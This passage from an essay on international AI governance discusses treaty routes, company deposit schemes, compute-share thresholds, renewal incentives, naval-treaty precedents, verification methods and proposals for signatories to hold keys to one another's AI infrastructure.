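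An AI commitment that starts with governments doesn't have to wait for a complete global treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe two quicker routes. The United States and China could begin with a treaty between themselves, or a larger group could sign a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. A framework convention can postpone the hard questions indefinitely, so some researchers want it to list the protocols and set dates for negotiating them.

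Companies should probably start on the duties that need no government, with a fixed date by which governments must add market access and inspection powers. If governments missed that date, the deposits would be returned and everyone could see which government had caused the delay. Politicians might use the companies' scheme as an excuse to do nothing, which is a reason to set an early date.

### What makes AI harder

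Shares of computing power quickly go out of date as new capacity is added. If developers outside the scheme added capacity equal to 35 per cent of the original total, the members' share would fall from 87 to 64 per cent, too little for them to break even. The threshold therefore has to use current shares, which the inspectors would recalculate every six months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI restraint while computing power grows. It suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because parties that expect to keep dealing with each other have more to lose by cheating. But renewal also gives dissatisfied members a convenient time to leave, as it does for brands in the Bangladesh Accord. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under most proposals to limit AI, the restrictions would eventually end because they also hold back useful technology.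 A developer that knows the end date may prepare to race as soon as the restrictions end.

**Military rivalry.** Downs and colleagues describe violations of the naval treaty of the 1920s. It allowed the United States and others to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules more seriously and often in secret. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. Penalties would also be hard to impose if an AI inspector found a secret military project, because the government responsible could call any penalty an attack on its security.

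Having few frontier developers helps with bargaining and peer pressure, but it makes each one harder to replace. Losing one small member hardly affects a treaty with 190 countries. In the six-developer example, the scheme can lose B2 and A2 and still meet the threshold, but any further departure takes it below.

Verification may be the hardest part. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into the chips. The easier methods can locate chips but cannot show whether a developer ran a safety test properly, so reaching the 40 per cent chance of detection that would deter A2 may require inspectors inside the company.

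Some researchers propose a much stronger form of control, in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, any signatory could then halt AI development by withholding its key. Punishment would no longer depend on a vote, a court or a trade ban. But a government could also withhold its key during an unrelated dispute, and a country whose hospitals and banks ran on the same chips would have good reason not to give other countries a key.
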